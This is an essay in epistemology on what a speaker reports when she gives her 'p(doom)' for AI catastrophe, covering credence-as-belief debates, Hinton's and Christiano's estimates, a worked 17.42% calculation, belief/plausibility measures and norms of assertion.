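Several philosophers have published proofs that seem to rule out any belief-first view. The simplest is Mark Schroeder's, which Lennertz (2023) reconstructs and answers in *Credences are Beliefs about Probabilities*.

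Suppose there is a single proposition, Q, that rational people believe exactly when their credence in doom is 20 percent. If Q is compatible with doom, a rational person could be certain of both. Her belief in Q would then require her credence in doom to be 20 percent, but her certainty of doom would require it to be 100 percent, so Q must rule out doom. The same reasoning about a person who is certain that doom won't come shows that Q must rule that out too. Doom either comes or it doesn't, so Q can't be true, and no rational person would believe it.

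Lennertz replies that there are two ways to read the claim that a person has a 20 percent credence in doom if and only if she believes that doom is 20 percent likely. On the first, the proposition she believes is the same for everyone, whatever their credences and evidence. On the second, it can differ from person to person and change as a person's evidence changes. Schroeder's proof refutes only the first reading. On the second, a person who is certain of doom may believe the proposition about Alice's evidence without being 20 percent confident of doom, because her credence is a belief about her own evidence.

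In his example, Fred knows only that a fair coin has landed. Sally knows that a witness who tells the truth exactly half the time told her another coin landed heads. Both are 50 percent confident of heads. Fred's credence is a belief about what his evidence supports, and Sally's is a belief about what hers supports, so they have the same credence by believing different things.

This is close to Moon and Jackson's view, so it raises the worry about lost disagreement again. Lennertz suggests, among other answers, that people who argue about a probability often assume they share the relevant evidence, in which case their assertions do conflict. Buchanan and Dogramaci avoid the proof's conclusion differently, because they have already denied Schroeder's assumption that the state of the world alone makes a belief true or false.

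### Circular definitions, young children and bees

David Christensen, whose objections Moon and Jackson discuss, asks what "probability" could mean if a credence is a belief about it. If it means the believer's own credence, then Alice's credence in doom is a belief about her credence in doom, which is circular. If it means a frequency, she would have to be thinking about how often doom happens in some class of similar cases, and she may never have considered such a class.

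The defenders agree with both points and appeal to evidential probability instead. But the circularity can return. One account of evidential probability, which Moon and Jackson list without endorsing, equates it with the confidence an ideal thinker would have in the same situation. If that is the best account, Alice's credence is a belief about an ideal thinker's credence, and the theory still hasn't explained what a credence is. Buchanan and Dogramaci leave open whether anyone can define evidential probability in simpler terms. Leaving this open avoids the circularity, but the theory then depends on a notion it doesn't explain.

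Another objection is that credences are simpler than thoughts about probability. Keith Frankish argues that children and animals can be more or less confident of things without having the concept of probability. Moon and Jackson reply that he has a statistical concept in mind, and that a much more basic one is enough. A fairly young child can think that Sally is probably at the mall and couldn't be at the North Pole. They also borrow an example from Seth Yalcin, who finds it natural to say that his dog thinks Yalcin *might* give it a bone.

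Bees are a harder case for the view that a credence is a belief about probability. If one patch of flowers has nectar nine times out of ten and another only five, and bees always check the better patch first, they act as if they were more confident about that patch. Yet it is hard to attribute a belief about likelihood to them. Moon and Jackson suggest that mechanisms below the level of belief guide the bees, much as a reflex pulls a person's hand off a hot stove before she knows it is hot. If so, the bees lack both the belief and the credence.

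That reply is reasonable but convenient, since it lets the defender reclassify any animal that looks like a counterexample. The objection matters less for p(doom), because everyone who states a p(doom) has the concept of probability. If bees do have credences, then a credence *can* exist without a belief about probability, but a human speaker might still never have one without the other.

### When the strength of the evidence is unclear

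A small change to the 5 and 65 percent example makes it a problem for the defenders. Suppose Alice is now uncertain about how strongly her evidence supports doom, rather than about the objective chance. She gives a weight of 3/4 to the possibility that her evidence supports doom to degree 0.05, and 1/4 to the possibility that it does so to degree 0.65. Averaging these leaves her 20 percent confident in doom. But she is certain that the *evidential* probability is not 20 percent, so it seems her credence can't be a belief that it is.

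Philosophers call this the Inscrutable Evidence Argument, and Lennertz's 2025 paper is a reply to it. He develops an example of Jason Konek's about a woman called Amy, who is wondering whether the post office has delivered her package. She knows that it has done so if and only if a certain enormous prime number, 2 to the power of 82,589,933 minus 1, ends in 1 or 3. She also knows that the last digit must be 1, 3, 7 or 9. Her evidence settles the matter, because anyone could work out the digit from the definition of the number, but she hasn't done so. She is 50 percent confident that the package has arrived, while knowing that the evidential probability is either 0 or 1. (The number ends in 1. The last digits of the powers of 2 repeat in the order 2, 4, 8, 6, and 82,589,933 is one more than a multiple of 4. So the package is there.)

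Moon and Jackson answer a similar case by distinguishing part of a person's evidence from all of it. In their example, Sally has complicated evidence and knows that it supports some claim either very strongly or very weakly. But her *total* evidence includes the fact that she can't tell which, and this total evidence may support the claim to degree 0.5. Buchanan and Dogramaci endorse this reply. The reply works fairly well for Alice. The published arguments may support doom to degree 0.05 or 0.65, but she also knows that well-informed people disagree about how strong those arguments are, and her total evidence could support doom to about 0.2.

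The reply works less well for Amy. By the ordinary rules of probability, if her evidence entails that the package has arrived, the probability of its arrival is 1, and adding facts about her poor arithmetic can't lower it. To get 0.5, the defenders need a kind of evidential probability that depends on what a person has worked out. Moon and Jackson seem to want one, because they say Fred was right to call a true equation very unlikely. But a probability that can be low for a necessary truth breaks the ordinary rules, and Buchanan and Dogramaci's explanation of irrational credences relies on those rules.

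Lennertz prefers to say that Amy *accepts* something she doesn't believe. Accepting a claim, in this sense, means relying on it for a particular purpose without being committed to its truth. An engineer can accept Newton's laws to work out where a water balloon will land, even though she believes Einstein's theory is correct. Another of Lennertz's characters, Zelda, calculates a restaurant tip several times and keeps getting either $45 or $55. Her parking meter is running out, so she accepts that the tip is $50 and divides it by five, knowing that $50 is wrong. Amy likewise accepts that delivery is 50 percent likely when she has to decide whether to ask a neighbour to check the porch.

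Lennertz leaves open whether this kind of acceptance counts as a credence. If it does, Alice's statement that her p(doom) is 20 percent is true, but it doesn't commit her to believing that the probability is 20 percent, and a critic who refutes that claim hasn't refuted anything she believes. If it doesn't, she only reasons and acts as if she had a 20 percent credence, so her report is strictly false. Lennertz leans towards this second answer because it keeps more of the advantages of the identity view, though it is a surprising thing to say about someone who has thought carefully about AI risk and reported the figure she would act on.

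Acceptance also seems too voluntary and too temporary to account for Alice's 20 percent. Zelda can choose to accept $50 and forget about it once everyone has paid. Alice can't choose how confident she is of doom, and her credence stays at 20 percent whether she is discussing careers or pensions.

### Confidence that goes against the evidence

In Lennertz's example, Amy doesn't know what her evidence supports. In a 2026 blog post, *Are credences beliefs about probability?*, Wolfgang Schwarz describes an agent who thinks she does know, but whose confidence doesn't follow it. She accepts bets on some claim and says she is confident of it, but judges it improbable on her evidence and on any other relevant evidence. He thinks this description is perfectly understandable, even if we consider her irrational. If "she is confident of it" simply *meant* "she believes that its evidential probability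 is high", the description should make no sense.

In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz (2025) argues that such a person can even be rational. He imagines that aliens build an exact duplicate of Earth and tell you that in ten years they will turn everyone on the original planet, but nobody on the copy, into a brain in a vat. Ten years later, your experiences and apparent memories are just like your double's. If evidence always counts against being a brain in a vat, yours suggests that you are the double. Schwarz thinks you should be confident that you are a brain in a vat, because you knew that you lived on the original Earth and have since learned nothing that gives you reason to doubt it. People who let their confidence follow the evidence in such cases can also lose money for certain. In another duplication story, you pay 90 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if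 you ever went to school. Once your double exists, you are no longer sure that your memories are real, and you sell the ticket back for 60 cents.

Buchanan and Dogramaci answer cases like this by identifying confidence with the belief that the probability is high, not with the belief that it is high *on one's evidence*. The two beliefs have different effects. Believing that rain is likely leads people to take umbrellas, while believing that some body of evidence makes rain likely is mainly useful for judging whether other people are being reasonable. So Schwarz's agent can have one belief without the other.

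This allows for such an agent, but it doesn't make her rational. Buchanan and Dogramaci hold that people should assess every probability claim by their own present evidence. If she knows what her evidence is, she should conclude that her own confident belief is false. They would have to say that the brain in the vat is making a mistake, which Schwarz denies. Lennertz offers the defenders some help with the objection about meaning by presenting the identity as a claim about what credences are, not as a definition of the word. Similarly, people could understand talk of water without hydrogen long before chemists established that there is no such thing. Even so, if an agent like Schwarz's could really exist, the identity fails whether or not it is a definition.

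Schwarz also shows how to repair the view. We can assess "the probability of doom is 20 percent" relative to an assignment of probabilities, as Yalcin does, rather than relative to a body of evidence. The assignment could represent someone's credences, even if they fit the evidence badly. Schwarz then grants, for the sake of argument, that "Alice's credence in doom is 20 percent" and "Alice believes that the probability of doom is 20 percent" are equivalent.

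But he denies that this reduces credence to belief. An ordinary belief represents the world as being a certain way, and the belief that the probability of doom is 20 percent doesn't. We might have to explain that belief as being 20 percent confident of doom, which would reduce the belief to the credence instead.

Schwarz has two further objections to the belief-first view. First, in standard decision theory, credences and desires explain what people should do. If credences are beliefs about probability, then Alice's belief that her train *probably* leaves at nine helps explain why she should go to the station, but her plain belief that it leaves at nine does not. Second, we could measure confidence from 0 to 100 or on a logarithmic scale, just as we could measure temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. He thinks that credences fundamentally consist in being more confident of some things than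 of others, and it is hard to see how such facts could be beliefs about a number.

Schwarz's repaired version weakens the critic's point that Alice believes the bare claim. If believing it is just being 20 percent confident of doom, she can admit that she believes it without committing herself to any claim about the evidence, and a proof that the evidence supports another figure won't show that her belief is false. The critic can still ask why her confidence doesn't match the evidence, but he could already have asked that about her credence.

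The repair fits Alice better than either evidential version. When she can't tell how strong the arguments are, she can sensibly say, "I'm 20 percent confident of doom, but I don't think that's what the evidence supports. It supports either 5 percent or 65 percent, and I can't tell which." On Moon and Jackson's account, she could say this sincerely only if by "the evidence" she meant only part of her evidence.

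## What state of mind does "my p(doom)" report?

In June 2024, during a question-and-answer session with METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, Geoffrey Hinton said of the existential threat from AI, "I actually think that the risk is more than 50%." He added that he doesn't give that figure, because other people think the risk is lower, and that a figure reflecting the opinions of everybody he knows would be about 10 to 20 percent.

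Nobody can be both more than 50 percent and only 10 to 20 percent confident of the same thing, so at most one of these figures is Hinton's credence. Yet he could have introduced either with "my p(doom) is". Other speakers use the same words to report the output of a model they like, or a number they think up because somebody asked.

### Hinton's own view and his overall view

Hinton's higher figure is what Aird (2021), in *Independent impressions*, calls an independent impression, the credence a person would have from their own reasoning before giving weight to other people's opinions. It can take in other people's *reasons*, but not the mere fact that they hold an opinion. If Yann LeCun argued to Hinton that AI systems will be easy to control, and Hinton found the argument good, Hinton's independent impression should fall. If Hinton learned only that LeCun thinks the risk is negligible,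 his independent impression should stay the same, but his all-things-considered credence, which also takes other people's opinions into account, should change. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Independent impression* gives Gregory Lewis's names for the two, "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered".

On Aird's definition, an independent impression is what somebody *would* believe if they ignored a lot of what they know. *Six Roles for Inclination*, a philosophy paper, describes a similar state that a person is actually in. A woman judges that a claim is true and then learns that most experts disagree. She concludes that the claim is probably false, but it still seems true to her, and she can't find the mistake in her reasoning. The paper calls her "inclined" toward the claim. Hinton may be inclined in this sense to think the risk is high, without relying on that inclination.

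Credences are supposed to guide bets and choices, so we can identify a person's credence by asking which figure they act on. If a doctor's own reading of a scan suggests a 60 percent chance of cancer, but several more experienced colleagues put it at 10 percent, she should decide about surgery using a figure that takes their opinions into account. Hinton's credence is 10 to 20 percent if he acts on that figure, but his words don't show that he does. People normally use "I actually think" to introduce what they believe, and he may give the lower figure mainly out of respect for his colleagues. In that case his credence is above 50 percent, and "10 to 20 percent" sums up the opinions of the people he knows.

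People still have a good reason to report their independent impressions. Suppose three researchers separately arrive at 50, 5 and 5 percent, then compare notes and all settle on the average, 20 percent. If each of them then says "my p(doom) is 20 percent", a newcomer will think three people reached the same conclusion independently. She would learn more from the original figures.

People who discuss p(doom) have not agreed on whether to give their independent impression or their all-things-considered belief. In the forum thread *When people ask for your P(doom)*, one person said he gives his independent impression, though his all-things-considered belief is similar. Another said his answer depends on who is asking and why. He said he often gives a "signaling answer", partly to start interesting conversations, and that this number is neither his real estimate nor odds he could bet at. If he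 presents it as his credence, his report is false, as Bob's was.

### A number from a favoured model

The LessWrong post *What's this probability you're reporting?* begins with an imaginary exchange. One person assigns 90 percent to a claim, another says that is very confident for someone who might be wrong, and the first replies that he was only reporting his "inside view" according to his models. The post argues that this reply sounds coherent but may not mean anything definite, because he could mean any of three kinds of model, and each causes problems.

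A deterministic model contains no probabilities. An engineer whose model shows a bridge standing may still call a collapse "unlikely" instead of impossible, but only because she doubts that the model includes everything relevant. A stochastic model does contain probabilities, such as those of random shocks in a model of the economy, but they normally represent how the system behaves, not the modeller's own doubts.

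The remaining possibility is that "my p(doom)" reports an average over several models. If nine of Alice's ten models end in doom and she weights them equally, the average is 90 percent. That figure depends on which models she chose and how she weighted them. If she made those choices by her overall judgement, the average is very close to her all-things-considered credence. Otherwise, most of the information is in how she chose, which we can't learn from the number alone.

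The post distinguishes credences from inside-view probabilities. For a Bayesian, it says, "I assign 90% probability to X" is well defined, and there are established theories of how to bet with credences, combine them and revise them when people disagree. No comparable theory exists for inside-view probabilities, so anyone who reports one should explain what it is.

A commenter offered a way to rescue the inside view. When Alice says that her inside-view figure is 50 percent, she could mean that she is 50 percent confident of doom *on the assumption that her model is correct*. That is a conditional credence, which Bayesians know how to handle. Suppose she is 25 percent confident that the model is correct and would put doom at 10 percent if it isn't. Her credence in doom is then

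0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.125 + 0.075 = 0.2

A commenter in the same discussion accepts the idea but doubts that such a number comes from the model. If a model implies doom whenever some quantity exceeds a threshold, and Alice is 50 percent sure that the quantity exceeds it, the 50 percent is just her credence about the quantity.

The post makes a good case that "my model gives 50 percent" needs explaining. It is less convincing about credences, because "perfectly well-defined" describes the credences of an ideal Bayesian, who has an exact degree of confidence in every claim. Whether Alice has an exact degree of confidence is a question about her psychology, which the theory of how to use credences doesn't settle.

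### Can a speaker be wrong about her own credence?

Someone who sincerely reports a credence can more easily be mistaken, at least about its details, than someone who sincerely says she is in pain. Tang, in *Transparency and Partial Beliefs*, points out that a person could be exactly 99.85 percent confident of something and know only that she is roughly 99 percent confident. Dogramaci (2016), in *Knowing Our Degrees of Belief*, thinks that nobody can honestly report exact credences about most ordinary matters "outside of a casino", but he can still tell that his confidence is fairly low in one thing, very high in another, and about fifty-fifty in a third.

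Alice could easily get her p(doom) wrong if she estimated it from how frightened she is. Frank Ramsey, whom Dogramaci quotes, observed that the beliefs we hold most strongly often come with practically no feeling at all, since nobody feels strongly about what they take for granted. Conversely, a 2 percent credence in human extinction might keep someone awake at night.

Alice might look at her own behaviour instead. In the tradition of Ramsey and David Lewis, a person's credences are the ones that, together with her desires, make the best sense of her choices. On this view, Alice could sincerely say 50 percent and be wrong about her own credence, because she lives like someone whose credence is 1 percent. But Dogramaci reports a serious objection. Even perfectly consistent choices fit more than one combination of credences and desires unless we assume that her credences obey the rules of probability,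 and critics ask why we should assume that about a real person.

Behaviour is an especially poor guide to someone's credence in doom. The following example is adapted from one about dying in a car accident in the forum thread about P(doom). Suppose Alice is 20 percent confident of doom, and somebody offers to sell her a contract for $10 that pays $100 if doom happens. She should expect it to pay $20 on average, but she turns it down because the money would be useless to her if everyone were dead. Someone who inferred her credence from what she would pay for the contract would put it close to zero. Her pension contributions are just as uninformative, since the pension matters only if she survives to collect it.

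You can also find out what you believe by looking at the world. The philosopher Gareth Evans noted that to answer whether you *think* there will be a third world war, you consider the same facts as you would to answer whether there *will* be one. Perhaps Alice can learn how confident she is of doom by asking how likely doom is.

Tang argues that if "likely" refers to an objective chance, Alice can't reliably find out how confident she is of doom by judging how likely it is, because she can be 20 percent confident of doom while certain that its chance is not 20 percent. And if "it's 20 percent likely" merely reports or expresses her confidence, Tang says, she isn't finding out about herself by judging the world.

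Dogramaci uses the expressive reading to explain how Alice can learn about her own credence. If "there probably won't be a catastrophe" expresses a low credence in catastrophe, then noticing that she says this, even silently to herself, gives her evidence that her credence is low. The evidence could mislead her, but she doesn't need a special feeling to have it. She may get a rough number by comparing doom with familiar chances. If she thinks of it as slightly more likely than rolling a six, her credence is a little above 17 percent.

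Larger errors are possible too. Tang discusses a therapy patient who denies that a friend betrayed her, then realises from her own behaviour that she has believed it all along. A researcher might similarly tell a colleague, sincerely but falsely, that her p(doom) is 2 percent, and discover years later that she had avoided having children because she expected a catastrophe.

### Numbers that change from day to day

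In April 2023 Paul Christiano published estimates including 22 percent for an AI takeover and 46 percent for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He warned readers to treat the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures", which presumably means that even the first digit is doubtful. He also said that he might give 50 percent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after, usually without having learned anything new.

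Christiano may have a stable credence that he reads slightly differently each time, in which case the average of his answers would be the best report. His confidence may instead go up and down, so that all three answers are accurate. Or he may have no exact credence, only a rough level of confidence that fits anything from about 33 to 66 percent, and pick a number from that range whenever somebody asks. He described his numbers as "an imprecise quantification of my belief that changes from day to day", but this wording doesn't show whether the belief changes or only the number he puts on it.

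His choices would be some evidence of whether his confidence really changes that much. If he makes the same research plans on days when he says 33 percent as on days when he says 66 percent, his confidence probably isn't doubling from one to the other. The figure he gives would then depend partly on the conversation.

Hinton's lower figure might also be a number of this kind. He later gave 10 to 20 percent again, this time for AI taking over, and TechSpot quotes him as calling it "just a wild guess". People don't usually call a report of their own confidence a guess. He was more likely guessing at the size of the risk, and it isn't clear that he had a settled credence before he guessed.

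### How Robins got 17.42 percent

Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, shows his working, so we can see what the decimals stand for. He starts from the "Doom Train", a list of claims compiled by Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show about AI risk. Anyone who denies that doom is coming has to accept at least one of them. Robins gives these probabilities:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
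| AI with human-level general ability isn't coming soon | 5% |
| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% |
| AI won't be a physical threat | 1% |
| Intelligence brings moral goodness | 15% |
| People will identify and stop a misaligned AI | 30% |
| AI won't try to conquer the universe | 25% |
| Aligning superintelligence is a tractable problem | 20% |
| Once people solve alignment, they will enjoy peace | 80% |
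| An unaligned superintelligence will spare humanity | 1% |

The totals he publishes fit the following arrangement. AI has hostile aims only if intelligence doesn't make it good, it wants to conquer, and alignment fails, which gives 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.51. Such an AI causes doom if it far surpasses people, can act physically, isn't stopped by anyone and spares nobody, which gives 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.70 × 0.99 = 0.6792. In the other 49 percent of cases AI has no hostile aims, but there is still a 20 percent chance that peace doesn't follow. Finally, all of this requires that advanced AI arrives:

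0.95 × (0.51 × 0.6792 + 0.49 × 0.20) = 0.4222

So his inside view is 42.22 percent. About 9 of those percentage points come from cases in which AI isn't hostile at all.

He then makes room for superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. In a 2026 survey their median probability that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 0.88 percent. Robins gives them a weight of 60 percent and himself 40 percent:

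0.88 + (42.22 − 0.88) × 0.4 = 17.42

He calls the weight "largely arbitrary" and mentions that he could have averaged logarithmically. These choices affect the result far more than the decimals do. A weight of 50 percent would have given 21.55 percent, and the 80 percent he assigned to the superforecasters a year earlier would have given 9.15 percent. If he had kept the 60 percent weight but averaged the logarithms of the odds, he would have published a p(doom) of about 5 percent.

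The decimals help readers check the calculation, because rounded figures like "about 40 percent" and "about 17 percent" would make it much harder to see how the steps fit together. But they aren't evidence that Robins is more confident of doom than of something he considers 17.3 percent likely. He says that he isn't especially confident in the number and has wide error bars in both directions. If someone found an arithmetic error and the answer became 17.9, he would hardly feel or do anything differently. The exact figure is the result of the calculation, and his credence is at best somewhere near it.

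Robins's 2025 essay had 2.76 percent in its title, though he now quotes the title and the result as 3.38 percent, presumably after a revision. In that essay his inside view came to about 37.5 percent, which, he recalls, "seemed far too high". He therefore reduced it by more than a factor of ten, using several "Bayes factors" that he now rejects. Dropping them accounts for most of the rise from 3.38 to 17.42 percent. Putting the old inside view into the new formula gives about 15.5 percent, so new opinions about AI account for only about 2 of the 14 points.

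Whether he was really 3.38 percent confident in 2025 depends on how he acted. He evidently had some sense of his own confidence before he finished calculating, since 37.5 percent seemed too high to him. If he then planned his life as someone who thought doom very unlikely, 3.38 percent was a fair report of a credence he had reached by bad reasoning. If he acted all along like someone whose credence was 15 percent, he misreported his credence in the essay, and the change in 2026 was mostly in how he estimated it.

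### Belief and plausibility

A speaker without an exact credence can give a range, such as "between 10 and 40 percent". A range is more honest than a falsely precise number, but it doesn't tell listeners how much she thinks she knows. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes two other numbers, which he calls *belief* and *plausibility* in a technical sense. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it.

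He explains them with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. One side definitely has a star, so your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so its Plausibility is 4/6. If you estimate the probability from the sides you have seen, you get 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from the three sides you haven't seen.

For AI risk, Lohn divides an expert's opinion into certainty that catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I), which add up to 1. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and he calculates the probability as C/(C + N). Suppose that Alice and Carol both have a p(doom) of 20 percent, but Carol thinks she knows very little:

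| | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 17% | 67% | 33% |
| Alice | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Carol | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 2% | 92% | 20% |

Alice thinks there are strong grounds for expecting safety, while Carol has hardly any grounds for expecting either outcome. A policymaker who hears "my p(doom) is 20 percent" from both of them would miss this difference.

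The difference also affects the result when an analyst combines opinions. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15 and 20 percent confident of catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's opinion is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32 percent, because each has some evidence for catastrophe and neither has any against it. If the rest is confidence that catastrophe won't happen, Dempster's rule, a standard method, gives a combined Belief of only 4.2 percent. Lohn acknowledges that other rules give other answers and that some cases produce paradoxes.

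We can't rely on his formula for probability to recover a person's credence from her Belief and Plausibility. An expert with a little evidence for doom, none against it and a great deal of ignorance might have C = 0.2, N = 0 and I = 0.8. The formula then gives a probability of 0.2/0.2, or 100 percent, although nobody in that position would be certain of doom.

The two numbers also don't replace a credence when Carol has to act. To decide whether to leave her job to work on AI safety, she needs either a single figure or a rule for choosing without one, because "somewhere between 2 and 92 percent" isn't enough to decide on. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

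## When is a speaker entitled to say each sentence?

Suppose Carol is 20 percent confident of doom but has hardly any evidence either way. She can say "my p(doom) is 20 percent" without claiming more than she knows. If she says "the probability of doom is 20 percent", a listener could fairly complain that she is in no position to say that, even if 20 percent is the correct figure. The complaint relies on a norm of assertion, a rule about what a speaker must know, believe or have evidence for to assert something properly.

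Philosophers disagree about what the rule is. The simplest proposal is that people should assert only what is true. Another is that they should assert only what they justifiably believe, so a speaker with good reasons does nothing wrong if her statement happens to be false. The most influential proposal, Timothy Williamson's, is that people should assert only what they know. This knowledge norm is the strictest of the three, because people know something only if it is true and they haven't just made a lucky guess. Everyone in the debate accepts that other considerations can outweigh the rule. Kvanvig points out in *Norms of Assertion* that breaking it is acceptable if somebody's life is at stake.

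### "It is raining but I don't know that it is"

The best-known argument for the knowledge norm starts from how odd it is to say "It is raining but I don't know that it is." The sentence can be true, since it often rains without a particular person knowing. But under the knowledge norm, a speaker may assert it only if she knows both halves, which is impossible. If she knows that she doesn't know it is raining, then she doesn't know it is raining.

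The truth norm doesn't explain the oddity, because both halves can be true at once. The justified-belief norm has trouble explaining it too. Someone with one ticket in a huge lottery has excellent reasons to believe both that it lost and that she won't know this until she sees the result. Yet "my ticket lost but I don't know that it did" sounds just as bad as the sentence about rain.

Williamson compares asserting something to giving an order, as Benton and van Elswyk (2020) explain in *Hedged Assertion*. A person who gives an order presents herself as having the authority to give it, and a person who asserts something presents herself as having the authority that comes from knowing it. Benton and van Elswyk also point out that "Jane, I believe, left the party, but I don't know that she did" sounds fine, whereas "Jane, I believe, left the party; indeed, I know that she did" is strange. People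 seem to add "I believe" when they don't know something, which suggests that they would need to know it to leave those words out.

Critics mainly object that the norm is too demanding. Suppose Alice checks the official timetable and tells a traveller that the train leaves at nine, but the railway changed the time an hour ago. She didn't know that the train left at nine, because that was no longer true, but it seems harsh to say that she should have kept quiet. Defenders can answer that she broke the rule but has a good excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?* describes how other philosophers have weakened the norm. Some treat knowledge as the standard for a *successful* assertion and allow people to make assertions that fall short of it. Others let the standard vary with the context, so that justified belief is sometimes enough.

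Alice can be excused for what she said about the timetable because she thought she knew it. People who say that the probability of doom is 20 percent, while aware that they don't know the figure, don't have that excuse.

### One norm, two requirements

We can test the two sentences about doom the same way. "My p(doom) is 20 percent, but I don't know that my p(doom) is 20 percent" sounds as odd as the sentence about rain, so a credence report seems to be subject to the ordinary norm of assertion. "The probability of doom is 20 percent, but I don't know that it is" sounds odd too. But there is nothing wrong with "my p(doom) is 20 percent, but I don't know what the probability of doom is."

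Whichever norm is right, then, it applies to both sentences but requires different things of the speaker:

| Norm | To say "my p(doom) is 20 percent" | To say "the probability of doom is 20 percent" |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Her credence must be 20 percent | The probability must be 20 percent |
| Justified belief | She must justifiably believe that her credence is 20 percent | She must justifiably believe that the probability is 20 percent |
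| Knowledge | She must know that her credence is 20 percent | She must know that the probability is 20 percent |

People can be wrong about their own credences, especially about the exact figure. But most speakers don't mean the figure exactly. Sarah Moss (2019), in *Full Belief and Loose Speech*, discusses the sentence "Jones arrived at the party at 3:00", which people can properly say in most conversations even if Jones arrived at 2:58. If "my p(doom) is 20 percent" is loose in the same way, Alice needs to know only that her credence is near 20 percent, which she probably does. If she said "exactly 20 percent", she would need to know the exact figure, which hardly anyone could. "The probability of doom is 20 percent" can be loose too, but that helps her less, because it is still very hard to know that the risk is near 20 percent.

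A speaker who says "the probability of doom is 20 percent" is being cautious about doom but not about the probability. *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief* (Williamson 2020) draws this distinction with two sentences. "Probably she is in Spain" is a tentative statement about where she is, whereas "It is probable that she is in Spain" is an outright statement about a probability. The sentence about doom is like the second, so the low number doesn't reduce what the speaker needs to know about the probability.

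### If the claim is about a chance or about evidence

If "the probability" means an objective chance, people can sometimes know it. In Williamson's example, Lottie has one of 10,000 tickets in a fair lottery. She knows that her ticket's chance of losing is 0.9999 and sets her credence accordingly, but she carefully avoids believing that it *will* lose. Her ticket wins. Williamson points out that she wasn't mistaken about anything. Even though her ticket won, she could properly have said beforehand "the probability that my ticket will lose is 99.99 percent" under any of the three norms. By the same reasoning, humanity surviving AI wouldn't show that people who gave doom a 20 percent chance had no right to do so.

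But Lottie knows the chance because she knows the rules of the lottery, and nobody knows anything comparable about AI. In the example of the 5 and 65 percent chances, Alice is in an even worse position, because she is certain that the chance isn't 20 percent. She can properly report her credence, but if she asserted that the probability of doom is 20 percent, and meant the chance, she would break even a rule that required speakers only to believe what they assert.

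If "the probability" means evidential probability, Alice has to know how strongly the relevant evidence supports doom. If that evidence is everything experts have found out, she also has to know what they have found. Here it matters a great deal which norm is right. Alice, who says 20 percent, and Bob, who says 2 percent, could both have thought carefully about the same evidence and have respectable reasons for their figures. Under the justified-belief norm, both might be entitled to assert them. But if the evidence supports only one figure, at most one of them meets the truth norm or the knowledge norm.

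Under the knowledge norm, speakers who don't know the precise probability of doom may still be able to assert a less precise claim, since it is easier to know. Someone who can't tell whether the evidence supports doom to degree 0.1 or 0.3 may still know that it supports doom to a degree greater than 0.01. She can then say "the probability of doom is more than 1 percent", which may be enough to argue for safety rules.

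On the expressivist reading, Alice's sentence has no ordinary truth conditions, so the truth norm doesn't obviously apply to it. An expressivist can replace the justified-belief norm with a rule that people should express only credences they have good reason to hold. The knowledge norm seems to forbid every such utterance, unless a credence can be knowledge.

### Moss on knowing that doom is 20 percent likely

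In *Probabilistic Knowledge*, Moss (2018) argues that a credence, such as 40 percent confidence that it is raining, can be knowledge in the same way that a full belief can.

On Moss's view, to believe that doom is 20 percent likely is to have a credence of 0.2 in doom, not to have a belief about a chance or about anybody's evidence. As in Yalcin's and Swanson's accounts, "doom is 20 percent likely" places a condition on probabilities instead of describing the world. If Alice's listeners accept what she says, they come to have the same credence, without first forming a belief about what her evidence supports. Moss adds that Alice can also *know* what she believes and asserts, so the knowledge norm applies to her assertion unchanged.

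Alice needs more than a justified credence, though. In *On Probabilistic Knowledge*, MacFarlane (2019) discusses Moss's example of a rodeo whose organisers know that 60 percent of the audience climbed the fence to avoid paying. The organisers are justified in being 60 percent confident that Elwood, who was in the audience, climbed the fence. But Moss denies that they *know* he is 60 percent likely to have done so, because they can't rule out that he is an exception to the statistics. She uses this to explain why they can't successfully sue him, even though civil courts require only that a claim be more likely true than not.

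Suppose Alice has read that one in five weak societies perished after meeting a much stronger one, and so has set her p(doom) at 20 percent. Her credence might be justified if she had nothing else to go on. But AI systems differ in many ways from human conquerors, so she can't rule out that AI is an exception. On Moss's view, she therefore doesn't know that doom is 20 percent likely. To know that, she would have to know enough about AI itself to rule out the important ways it might differ from those cases.

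She could also have the right credence by luck. Suppose the evidence does support 20 percent, but Alice took the figure from a reputable report, where it was a misprint for 2 percent. Her credence would be justified and match the evidence, but it wouldn't be knowledge. Edmund Gettier made cases like this famous for full beliefs, and Moss argues that they exist for credences too.

One objection to knowledge of this kind relies on the rule that nobody can know what is false. Doom will either come or not, and it isn't 20 percent likely in either case, so it seems that nobody can know that it is 20 percent likely. Moss answers that Alice can be certain that doom will either come or not come without being certain that it will or certain that it won't. The argument would work only if one of those certainties were right.

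MacFarlane accepts this answer but thinks a difficulty remains. Suppose you know that a coin you flipped is 50 percent likely to have landed heads. Then you look and become certain that it landed tails. Your new certainty conflicts with what you knew before, and nobody can know what is false. So before you look, you have to expect that your next belief will be false, and after you look, you have to say that you never knew heads was 50 percent likely.

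If doom never comes, people in the distant future will similarly have to say that Alice didn't know it was 20 percent likely and that Bob didn't know it was 2 percent likely. MacFarlane's solution is to make the truth of such claims relative to the person who assesses them, but Moss rejects it. She can still say that Alice's credence was justified, although MacFarlane doubts that her view allows even this. If he is right, people who know the outcome can't use Moss's version of the knowledge norm to tell careful forecasters from careless ones.

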